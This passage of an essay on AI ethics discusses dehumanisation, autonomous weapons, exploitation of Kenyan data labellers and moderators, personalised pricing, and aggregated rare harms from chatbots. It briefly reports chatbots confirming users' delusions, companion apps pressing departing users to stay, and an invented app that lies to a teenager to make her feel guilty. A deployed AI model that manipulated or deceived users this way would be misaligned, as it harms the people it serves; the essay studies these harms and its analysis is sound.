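One could object that treating people as profiles is not new. Motor insurers were charging young drivers higher premiums long before machine learning. In 1970, a bank clerk who looked up an applicant's age and income in a printed table was treating her as a profile too. Impersonal rules can also protect dignity, because an applicant who qualifies under a rule doesn't have to charm an official or hide her accent.

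The reply refutes the idea that calculation by a machine is dehumanising in itself, but not the rest of the argument, because a clerk using a table can wrong people too. The important questions are whether the applicant can put forward something the procedure left out, and whether anyone with the power to change the decision will consider it. If the lender lets her send in her job offer and takes it seriously, it has stopped treating her as a mere profile, whatever software it uses. A human reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends does nothing for her. Automation makes the problem worse mainly by making it easy to remove everyone who might have listened. A model shared by many lenders could also lead all of them to reject her.

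People do experience such decisions as degrading. The title of an early study by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), comes from one participant's reaction. In three experiments, people considered imaginary decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotion, with different styles of explanation. They worried about arbitrariness, about generalising from other people, and about indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several, so no single style removed the objection.

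Later work on management by algorithm suggests a more specific cause. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) compared reactions to identical personnel decisions attributed to either an algorithm or a human manager. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654, participants thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair because they assumed it had ignored qualities that are hard to quantify. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) found that people managed by algorithms were less inclined to help their colleagues, apparently because they saw those colleagues more as objects.

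These studies measure perceptions, which can be mistaken in either direction. A worker may feel degraded by a system that takes more about her into account than her old manager did. A job applicant may feel comfortable being interviewed by a friendly chatbot, even though no one will ever read her answers. Under the dignity argument, only the applicant has grounds for complaint.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

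Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If the targets are people, it may identify them by heat, shape, movement or a combination of these. This is the hardest case for the view that sorting people by profile is acceptable as long as it is accurate, because a person who has been killed can't appeal.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over humans. In Nussbaum's terms, people who use an autonomous weapon treat the target as violable and fungible, since the weapon would attack anyone who matched its target pattern. They also deny the target's subjectivity, because nobody considers that this particular person is about to die.

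Critics of the argument answer that war has always been like this. An artillery crew shells a map reference without knowing who is there, a landmine doesn't distinguish a soldier from a child, and a sniper gives the target no hearing. Human soldiers also rape, torture and take revenge, and if Over is right, much of this cruelty depends on recognising that the victims are human. Autonomous weapons can't enjoy humiliating anyone. If they also killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would be odd to accept the extra deaths soldiers cause because a human had considered the victims.

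A 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court helps to show how much of the dignity argument against autonomous weapons still holds. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be using the innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. But it saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. Holding attackers to the consequences of their choices treats them as responsible people. By the same reasoning, killing an enemy fighter need not be dehumanising, but someone must have grounds for thinking that this person is a fighter and has not surrendered. A human who relies on a heat signature may also lack such grounds. But a soldier who sees a man drop his rifle can decide not to fire, while an autonomous weapon will hold fire only if its makers anticipated the situation and its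 sensors detect it.

The argument gives a good reason to require human judgement over attacks on people, especially near civilians, but a much weaker reason to object to a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The wrong it identifies must also be weighed against the number of deaths, and nobody yet knows whether removing human judgement would raise or lower that number.

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that states at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the states left open whether it will be legally binding.

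### Whether humanlike machines change how people see one another

The remaining worry is that, as machines become more humanlike, people may start to see other people as more like machines in ordinary life. The main evidence comes from *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024).

Kim and McGill base their explanation on how people use examples. Thinking about one politician caught in a scandal lowers people's trust in politicians generally, because they treat that politician as typical of the category. Psychologists call this assimilation. If an example is too extreme to seem typical, people use it as a standard of comparison instead. In one earlier experiment, people rated themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. Kim and McGill predicted that a machine with apparent feelings would seem close enough to human to affect people's idea of humans. Because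 people still think machines have less of a mind than humans, this would lower their view of humans.

They tested this in five online experiments and registered their plans for each in advance. The table gives the main results. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
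|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, out of 7: 3.04 against 2.64 (*d* = 0.38) |
| 2 | 451 | The same videos, with human-level abilities | Dehumanisation score, out of 7: 3.32 against 2.99 (*d* = 0.32) |
| 2 | (same study) | The same videos, with superhuman vision | Dehumanisation score: 2.83 against 3.16 (*d* = −0.37) |
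| 3 | 651 | An AI therapist, an AI for medical diagnosis, or a program that summarises surveys | Dehumanisation score: 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 |
| 4 | 280 | An article on AI as good, or as poor, at understanding emotions | Chose an Amazon gift card: 65% against 52% |
| 5 | 331 | A customer-service assistant that responds to emotions, or one that writes summaries | Donated a bonus to staff: 37% against 50% |

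In Study 1, participants watched Atlas, a two-legged robot, and then read about three plans: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse staff with wristbands. Those who had seen the robot dance thought it had more of a mind and objected less to the plans, though the difference in objections was statistically significant only for the shakes and the capsules. Both groups' average scores were below the middle of the scale, so seeing the robot dance weakened people's opposition to harsh treatment but did not make them favour it.

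Study 2 measured how people saw humans in general, for instance whether they were "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The dancing robot increased dehumanisation when its abilities seemed comparable to a person's. When participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision, watching it dance made them see humans as *more* human. Kim and McGill take this as evidence against the rival explanation that impressive machines simply make humans look incompetent. If that were the cause, the robot with X-ray vision should have increased dehumanisation further.

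Study 3 tested which AI abilities affect dehumanisation. Participants read about one of three invented services: an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a diagnostic system that they saw as clever but unfeeling, or a survey program. The therapist raised dehumanisation scores, but the diagnostic system did not. The increase was clearest for mechanistic dehumanisation (*d* = 0.26 compared with the survey program), and there was no significant difference in animalistic dehumanisation.

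Study 4 measured assimilation directly by asking participants to place AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed and mature human). Reading that AI understood emotions raised AI's average rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the person's from 83 to 78. The gap shrank by 20 points, about 14 of which came from AI's higher rating. In Study 5, participants who read about an emotionally responsive assistant rated a human operator as slightly less human, at 84 compared with 88. They were also less likely to donate their 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of the company's customer-service staff.

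The last two outcomes have simpler explanations. An article full of praise for AI might make people warm to a technology company such as Amazon. And if an assistant can handle customers' emotional needs, participants may reasonably conclude that the human staff have an easier job and need the fund less. In both studies, lower ratings of humans were statistically linked to the choices people made, which is consistent with Kim and McGill's account but can't show that the ratings caused the choices. Studies 2 and 3 are better evidence for the change in perception because they measured it directly, but they didn't measure how participants treated other people.

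*AI-induced dehumanization* reports three more experiments in an appendix. In the largest, 844 people read about a furniture-shopping site. When the site offered an AI designer, people said they would donate 1,318 of a possible 5,000 points to a housing charity if the designer had a cartoon mascot and a conversational style, compared with 1,716 if it didn't. The mascot made no significant difference on a version of the site without AI. This suggests that a friendly character has this effect only if it seems to have a mind.

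Eight experiments with similar results make it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance. But several of the key results were only moderately strong statistically, no independent team appears to have published a replication, and all of the experiments measured people within minutes of watching a video or reading a short text. The title of a London School of Economics news item, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, claims more than the evidence supports. Kim was more careful, telling Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, that the research doesn't suggest AI is inherently harmful to people's social lives, and that the problem arises when people unconsciously judge humans and machines by the same standard.

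It is also unclear which condition a current chatbot resembles. It sounds sympathetic, like the AI therapist, but it can also read a long book in seconds, which may seem as alien as X-ray vision. People also still distinguish between humans and machines in some ways. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) showed 201 participants a picture of a woman who worked in a health shop, and described her either as human or as a future robot that was perfectly humanlike. Participants were less willing to attribute consciousness, empathy or a soul to the robot. This result is compatible with assimilation, which depends on people ranking machines below humans. But it also suggests that people may put even a very humanlike machine in a separate category, which would weaken assimilation.

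Months of conversation with a companion chatbot might have stronger effects than a two-minute video, or people might get used to it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that lonely people see more of a mind in AI, so if Kim and McGill are right, the people most affected may be those with the fewest human relationships to counter the effect. The Oxford Internet Institute has been running a project through 2026 on whether language models change what people expect of others, and whether this affects how much people help or harm each other. Its results should be more informative than another short experiment.

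Some researchers think people may also come to see *themselves* differently. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a tendency to see human minds as working like language models. It distinguishes this from dehumanisation, which typically denies humanness to others and often has moral consequences. Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) reports an untested theory that people who talk to social chatbots slowly become clearer, more consistent and more predictable, to suit what the software can handle. Inci Toral-Manson, one of the theory's authors, points to job applicants who write for screening software and writers who avoid certain punctuation so nobody mistakes them for a chatbot. These are sensible adjustments to how other people use AI and don't show a change in identity.

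### Personhood for machines

If humanlike machines lower people's view of humans, giving machines the status of persons might worsen dehumanisation. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that humanising robots further dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of humanlike language in chatbots, repeats the claim that such language dehumanises people. It cites an argument by the linguist Emily Bender but doesn't test the claim.

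In one version of the argument, machines with legal personhood would compete with people. A legal person can own things, make claims and take up a court's time, and if a company could blame a machine for an injury, the victim might be left with nobody worth suing. Another version concerns the standard a machine would have to meet. If fluent, sympathetic conversation were enough to make something a person, people who can't speak fluently, such as some people with dementia, might seem to be lesser persons. This second version is more troubling and is a reason not to base moral status on conversation.

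Neither version shows that humans must lose standing when something else gains it. Companies have long been legal persons, and laws against cruelty to animals haven't made people care less about children. If a machine did have feelings, ignoring them could be a wrong in its own right. Kim and McGill's results don't settle the matter either, because their experiments varied what people believed about a machine's abilities, not its legal or moral status. On their account, the danger comes from machines that seem nearly human but lesser. If people came to regard a machine as a full equal, there would be no lower rating of the machine to pull down their rating of humans.

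## Exploitation: taking unfair advantage of workers, data subjects and users

A company can see people as fully human and still take unfair advantage of them. Exploitation differs from abuse in that the exploiter benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hospital that works junior doctors for long hours at low pay may be exploiting them, whereas a supervisor who insults medical students is abusing them, since nobody gains from the insults. Exploitation can also leave the exploited person better off. Suppose a hiker has run out of water in the desert, and a passing trader sells her some for $1,000. He saves her life, but most people would say he exploits her.

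### What makes an advantage unfair

One natural view is that exploiters take too large a share of the gains from a deal. Suppose an hour of a worker's time is worth $10 to an employer, and the worker has so few alternatives that she would accept $2. Any wage in between benefits both sides, and together they gain $8. If the employer pays $3, he gains $7 and she gains $1.

This test fails in the hiker's case. If she values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 from buying the water, while the trader gains less than $1,000, so by this test she is exploiting him because she gets the larger share.

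The philosopher Alan Wertheimer avoids this result by comparing the price with what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. Water would cost a dollar or two there, so $1,000 is unfair however much the hiker gains. It is hard to decide which pressures are undue. Someone who left her lunch at home is willing to pay more than usual for a sandwich, but the seller doesn't wrong her by charging the normal price.

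Robert Goodin starts from a duty to protect vulnerable people. On his account, exploiters press their advantage against someone they ought to protect, however that person became vulnerable. The trader therefore owes the hiker a reasonable price even if she foolishly set out without water. Critics reply that people will take more risks if they know that others must rescue them cheaply. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, also focuses on vulnerability, but denies that exploitation is unjust by definition. On his view, we object to exploitation because it is shameful to use people's vulnerability and degrading to have it used against you.

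Karl Marx saw exploitation as a feature of the economy as a whole. Workers who own no factories or land must sell their labour or starve. For part of the day they produce goods worth as much as their wages, and for the rest they produce surplus value, which the employer keeps. Marx defined the rate of exploitation as surplus value divided by the value of wages. If workers need six hours of a twelve-hour day to cover their wages, the rate is 6/6, or 100%. This calculation assumes that labour is the source of all value, which most economists no longer believe. G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation does not need that assumption, because workers make the *things* that have value, and employers take part of what those things are worth.

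John Roemer defined exploitation in terms of property rather than wages. Roughly, group A exploits group B if A dominates B, and if B would gain at A's expense by leaving with an equal share of society's property. Roemer added the domination condition because of cases like one from Jon Elster, in which a puritan group works hard only because it enjoys despising its lazy neighbours. The puritans benefit from their neighbours' existence but don't seem to be exploiting them.

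Nicholas Vrousalis treats domination as central to exploitation. In his view, exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over others, whether or not the terms are unfair. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller has some power over a hungry customer and profits from it, which seems innocent unless the price is unfair. It seems better to add domination to unfairness as a reason for concern than to replace unfairness with it.

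### How a helpful deal can be worse than no deal

All these accounts face a puzzle when both sides agree to a deal and gain from it. A technology company does nothing wrong by hiring nobody in Nairobi. If it hires people there on poor terms, they agree to the terms and end up better off, and nobody else loses. It seems odd to condemn the company for helping a little rather than not at all. Philosophers call this thought the nonworseness claim. Barnes's *Exploitation as a Path to Development* describes how people use it to defend sweatshops.

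One could accept the claim and conclude either that exploiters are less blameworthy than we thought, or that rich companies that offer poor people nothing are more blameworthy than we thought.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that sweatshop owners must pay a non-exploitative wage even though they have a right not to hire anyone. Similarly, nobody has to adopt a stray dog, but someone who does must feed it properly, even if it ate less on the street. According to *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*, people who take this view usually point to a wrong in the transaction that would not exist if the parties had never dealt with each other.

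*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* raises a serious objection to the view that an unfair division of the gains is enough to make a deal wrong. It argues that when people validly consent to an unfair share, their consent makes the unfairness permissible, much as consenting to a boxing match makes a punch permissible. The objection has less force when one side hid what the work involved, or when the other side had no reasonable way to refuse, because the consent may then not be valid.

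The most convincing answer to the puzzle is a duty that begins only when a company hires someone, which seems merely to describe how we already judge employers. Even so, governments shouldn't necessarily ban exploitative deals, because a ban can take away a poor person's best option. A minimum price works better when the buyer can afford to pay more and would still want the deal. Governments can also make workers less vulnerable, for example by giving them an income to fall back on.

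### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

The best-known case in AI began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with staff in Nairobi. Workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

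OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, including a bonus for handling explicit material, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

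All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse the material without penalty, and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. The payslips make the evidence on pay fairly strong. Four anonymous interviews are good evidence that the work traumatised some people, but they can't show how many.

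Sama ended the contracts in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Most of the workers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". This is what we would expect from the nonworseness claim, at least for workers who thought the money was worth the distress.

### Splitting the gains from a labelling contract

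A simplified example shows how much a judgement about exploitation depends on costs that nobody has published. The contract price is $12.50 an hour and take-home pay is $1.50, both in line with the reported figures. The other numbers are invented: the labels are worth $20 an hour to the client, the contractor spends $8 an hour on everything except take-home pay, and the worker would accept any job that paid at least $1 an hour.

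| Party | Calculation | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Client | $20.00 − $12.50 | $7.50 |
| Contractor | $12.50 − $8.00 − $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Worker | $1.50 − $1.00 | $0.50 |

The three parties gain $11 in total, of which the worker gets less than 5%. An equal split would give each of them about $3.67 and raise her pay to $4.67.

Now suppose she is more desperate and would accept as little as 20 cents. At the same pay, her gain rises to $1.30, and her share of the total more than doubles to 11%. The deal looks fairer by this measure only because her alternatives are worse, which is the same problem as with the hiker.

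Wertheimer's test avoids this by comparing her pay with what she would earn if she knew what the passages contained and several employers were competing for her. If that is $3 an hour, she is underpaid by $1.50, and the contractor could pay the difference and still make a profit. But if the contractor's other costs were $10.50 instead of $8, it would make only 50 cents an hour and couldn't cover the difference unless the client paid more. The gap between $12.50 and $1.50 therefore doesn't show who is taking unfair advantage of the worker.

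Trauma may also mean that she doesn't gain at all. If she would have wanted another 75 cents an hour to put up with the distress the work causes, her real gain of 50 cents becomes a loss of 25 cents, and the nonworseness claim no longer applies. Her agreement to the job also counts for less if she couldn't have foreseen the distress.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

The main lawsuits concern other Sama workers, who reviewed posts for Facebook, but the complaints are similar. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, alleges that Facebook's owner, Meta, exploited him and his colleagues and damaged their mental health. About 185 others challenged the loss of their jobs and sought $1.6 billion. Some told reporters they had earned $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

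Much of the dispute concerns whether Meta owes anything to people it never formally employed. A Kenyan labour judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked with its software, and ordered medical and psychiatric care for them, as the legal blog Conflict of Laws recounts. Mediation in 2023 failed. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that people could sue Meta in Kenya.

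The moderators then waited through 2025 for a decision. The labour court postponed its rulings again in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings for trauma and exploitation in a separate claim.

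The contractor, Sama, announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April after it lost a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits, according to Perrigo (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the human rights group The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

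Defenders of outsourcing can argue that the litigation led to more than a thousand job losses. The moderators can reply that outsourcing let Meta end a contract and leave them to pursue a firm that may have little money left. Both arguments may be right. The ruling on who employed the moderators is very important because a claim against a company in liquidation may be worth little.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* cites an NTV Kenya report that migrant moderators at Sama would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs, and would then lose access to the courts. This would concern both Goodin and Vrousalis, because a worker who risks deportation by complaining is in a weak position even if her pay is reasonable.

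### People whose work and behaviour become training data

Most people whose writing trains a language model have made no agreement with its developer, whereas data labellers at least agree to a wage. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on about 500 billion words from books, forums, websites and other sources, without asking most of the writers. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, calls this the exploitation of a collective resource. He also applies the charge to everyday online behaviour, such as tagging friends' faces in photographs, which he regards as a new form of labour that companies use without paying for it.

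"Theft" is usually the wrong word for copying people's work to train models. A thief deprives the owner of something, whereas a company that copies a forum post leaves the post where it was. The company may still infringe copyright, and how it got its copy can matter. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train models on books it had bought, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. The word "theft" fits the pirated library better than the training. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

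Whether training a model on people's writing without paying them is exploitation depends partly on how we measure each person's contribution. Under one test from economics, an employer exploits a worker by paying less than the worker's marginal product, the extra output that comes from adding that worker. Removing a single post from 500 billion words of training data would make no detectable difference to the model, so the post's marginal product is roughly zero and its author loses nothing by going unpaid. The same is true of almost every other post, but there would be no model if all of them were removed. By this test, a company could take everyone's writing and exploit nobody, which is hard to believe.

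If a company made $1 billion from a model trained on 500 billion words and split all of it among the writers by word count, they would get a fifth of a cent per word. The author of a 1,000-word post would get $2, and a novelist with two million words in the data would get $4,000. Sending $2 to millions of people would be impractical, so if the public is owed something, a tax or a shared fund makes more sense than individual payments.

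Benefiting from other people's writing is probably not always exploitative either. Novelists learn from library books without paying every author. Someone who answered a stranger's question about plumbing in 2012 wanted to help and is no worse off now, so using the answer as training data is probably neither exploitation nor theft. An illustrator has a much stronger case if a company trains a system on her pictures and then sells imitations to her clients. She has lost income to a product built partly from her own work and had no chance to refuse or negotiate, so she has plausibly been exploited. Someone whose private family photographs end up in a dataset has a different complaint, about privacy, which payment might not resolve.

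Behavioural data falls somewhere in between. Users of X's feed supply the likes and replies that its ranking model learns from, and they get a free service in return. This resembles a deal, but few users know what their data is worth, and they can rarely use the service without sharing the data. Both facts would be relevant under Wertheimer's test, but neither shows that the service is worth less to users than what they give up.

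### Prices set from personal data

Personal data can also help a seller estimate how much a particular customer would pay. John Locke thought a fair price could reflect general scarcity but not one buyer's desperation. A merchant could fairly sell corn for more in Dunkirk, where there was almost a famine, than in Ostend, where there was plenty, because each price was the going rate for the place. But if anchors normally cost £100, Locke thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one.

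A taxi app that raises everyone's fares during a storm is like the merchant in Dunkirk. If it raises the fare only for a passenger whose phone shows she is travelling to a hospital, it is treating her like the captain. Only the second practice is personalised pricing in the strict sense, because the seller uses data about an individual to set that individual's price.

Personalised pricing can also help poorer customers. Suppose a coach seat costs $40 to provide, one traveller would pay up to $60 and another up to $100. A company that must charge a single price earns more by selling one seat at $100 (a profit of $60) than two at $60 (a profit of $40), so the first traveller stays at home. With personalised prices of $60 and $100, both travel and the company makes $80. This seems acceptable if the second traveller is simply richer, but if she would pay $100 because her mother is dying, the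 company is profiting from her distress. A system that predicts only what people will pay can't tell these cases apart.

Benjamin Ferguson holds that exploiters must believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. On this view, a company could be exploiting a customer even when a model set the price and no manager knew why, if the company ought to have known that the price wronged her. A company that lets a model set prices from location and browsing data without checking whether it charges people more in emergencies is negligent in much the same way as one that rewards a chatbot for engagement without checking how the chatbot gets it.

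Regulators know more about what pricing tools can do than about what customers pay. In a study the European Commission published in 2018, researchers posing as shoppers visited 160 online shops in eight countries. About 61% of the shops personalised the order of their offers. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%. The measurements are direct but now old, and a shopper with an artificial profile may not be shown the prices a real customer would see.

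In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from documents obtained from companies that sell pricing tools and advice. The documents showed that sellers could use a person's location, browsing history and even mouse movements, and that the companies had at least 250 clients. To protect confidential information, the staff illustrated the risks with hypothetical cases, such as a site that identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the results. The findings are good evidence that the tools exist and that businesses buy them, but it is still an inference that many customers pay more because of them, or that vulnerable customers pay the most.

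### Paid features for lonely or young people

Selling to lonely people isn't exploitative in itself, any more than selling hearing aids to deaf people is. A companion app that charges everyone the same modest price may give a lonely customer good value. The concern is greater if the company raises the price because she is lonely, sells her features she wouldn't want if she understood them, or designs the product to keep her lonely. On Goodin's account, a company also has more reason to hold back when its customer is a child.

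There is little evidence about spending on companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that the apps often try to keep departing users talking, but they measured time and messages, not purchases. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots. Such an order shows what a regulator suspects. To show that the apps take more money from lonely users, researchers would need to measure loneliness when people sign up, then compare lonely users with others on what they spend, what they pay for each feature and whether they regret it.

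### Exploitation and manipulation in the companion app

The invented case of the fifteen-year-old and her companion app combined exploitation with manipulation, but changing a few details separates them.

Suppose the app never pleads with her to stay. It offers the memory upgrade once, in the afternoon, with an accurate description and a clear price of $30 a month. Other users pay $5. The company charges her more because it used a model to infer from her conversations that she has nobody else to talk to, and it discloses this in the offer. She thinks it over for a week and decides that the upgrade is worth $30 to her. The company hasn't manipulated her, because nothing bypassed her capacity to decide for reasons, but it has exploited her by using what she confided to charge her six times the normal price. Similarly, the contractors who label her conversations could be underpaid even if their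 contracts are clear and accurate.

In another version, the upgrade costs everyone $5 and the contractors earn good wages. The designers worry that she isn't getting enough sleep, so at ten each evening the app falsely tells her that it feels ill and has to rest. She feels guilty about keeping it awake and goes to bed. The company has manipulated her with a lie that made her feel guilty, but it hasn't exploited her, because it loses an hour of her attention and gains nothing.

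## Do many small or rare harms add up to a large one?

The invented companion app has had only one user so far, but a real one may have millions. Some critics argue that a harm too rare or too slight to worry about in one person's life may be serious once a system reaches enough people.

### The argument step by step

1. A system reaches N people.
2. Using it raises their average chance of suffering some harm from p0 to p1.
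3. Each case of that harm has size h.
4. We can add together harms to different people.
5. So the system adds harm equal to N × (p1 − p0) × h.

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and it raises their yearly risk of a mental health crisis from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. That means 5,000 more crises a year. If each person in crisis loses half a year of good health, users lose 2,500 years of good health annually. In a town with 50,000 users, the chatbot would cause one extra crisis every two years, which no doctor there could notice.

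The formula applies the comparative test of harm by including p0, the chance that the same people would have come to harm without the system. This is usually the hardest number to find. Data can't settle whether harms to different people can be added at all, because that is a moral question. The cases need not be connected, so the argument is separate from the worry that many people who rely on one model will suffer the same error.

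### Why automation raises the number of people reached

Manipulating someone through conversation used to take another person's time. A gang of scammers would need about 31,000 people working eight-hour shifts to hold a million fifteen-minute conversations a day. At $10 an hour, each conversation would cost $2.50. If one target in a thousand handed over $500, the gang would take in an average of 50 cents per conversation and lose $2. If software could hold the same conversation for one cent, the gang would make 49 cents. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how cheap conversation makes it worthwhile to target people human scammers would have ignored. Human staff may also refuse the work, take pity on a target or go to the police.

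Television and mass advertising reached millions without this labour long before chatbots, but an advertisement can't reply to someone or adjust to what they have just said. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) puts ChatGPT alone at 900 million weekly users. The hours in a day still limit how long each person can talk to a chatbot.

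### What companies have published about rare, severe cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, says that 0.07% sounds small but can be "quite a few people" among hundreds of millions of users.

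The groups overlap, so we can't add them together. Some people may also have been counted wrongly, as OpenAI acknowledges by comparing its method to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects 100 people in a million, and a test catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, the test will flag about 1,100 people, about 1,000 of them healthy.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment, which is broader than distress. They had a model rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This is seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could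 have such an effect. For example, they rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

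Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. The researchers think these rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the rates could also be too high, because the model doing the rating may have mistaken polite agreement for a new belief, and some users may already have held the belief before the conversation.

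The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Multiplying a single average by a chatbot's total number of users therefore gives a poor idea of who is at risk.

AI companies publish these figures themselves, and Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warns in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University that such companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Neither set of figures is flattering, but outsiders can't check them against the conversations.

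### How many people would have been unwell anyway

OpenAI's figures estimate how common people in trouble are among its users, and Anthropic's describe what happens in conversations, so none of these figures is a rate of harm caused. The formula requires the difference between p1 and p0, and nobody has measured p0 for these users.

Even a harmless chatbot with 800 million users would receive many messages about suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 5.2% of American adults, or about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, 0.1% of adults would have them in any given week. This is close to OpenAI's 0.15%, but the figures aren't really comparable, because OpenAI counted explicit signs of planning or intent, and many people with suicidal thoughts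 never mention them to a chatbot.

About 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 800 million users, we would expect about 216,000 new cases a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be almost 11,000 more. A randomised trial would need to follow about 24 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. An effect this large in total could therefore be practically impossible to detect with a randomised trial.

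The general population may also be the wrong comparison. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* found that users of a mental health chatbot screened positive for suicide risk more often than patients in ordinary outpatient care had in other studies. Most of the users who screened positive said they were already receiving psychiatric care. This suggests that p0 may be higher for such users than for the general population.

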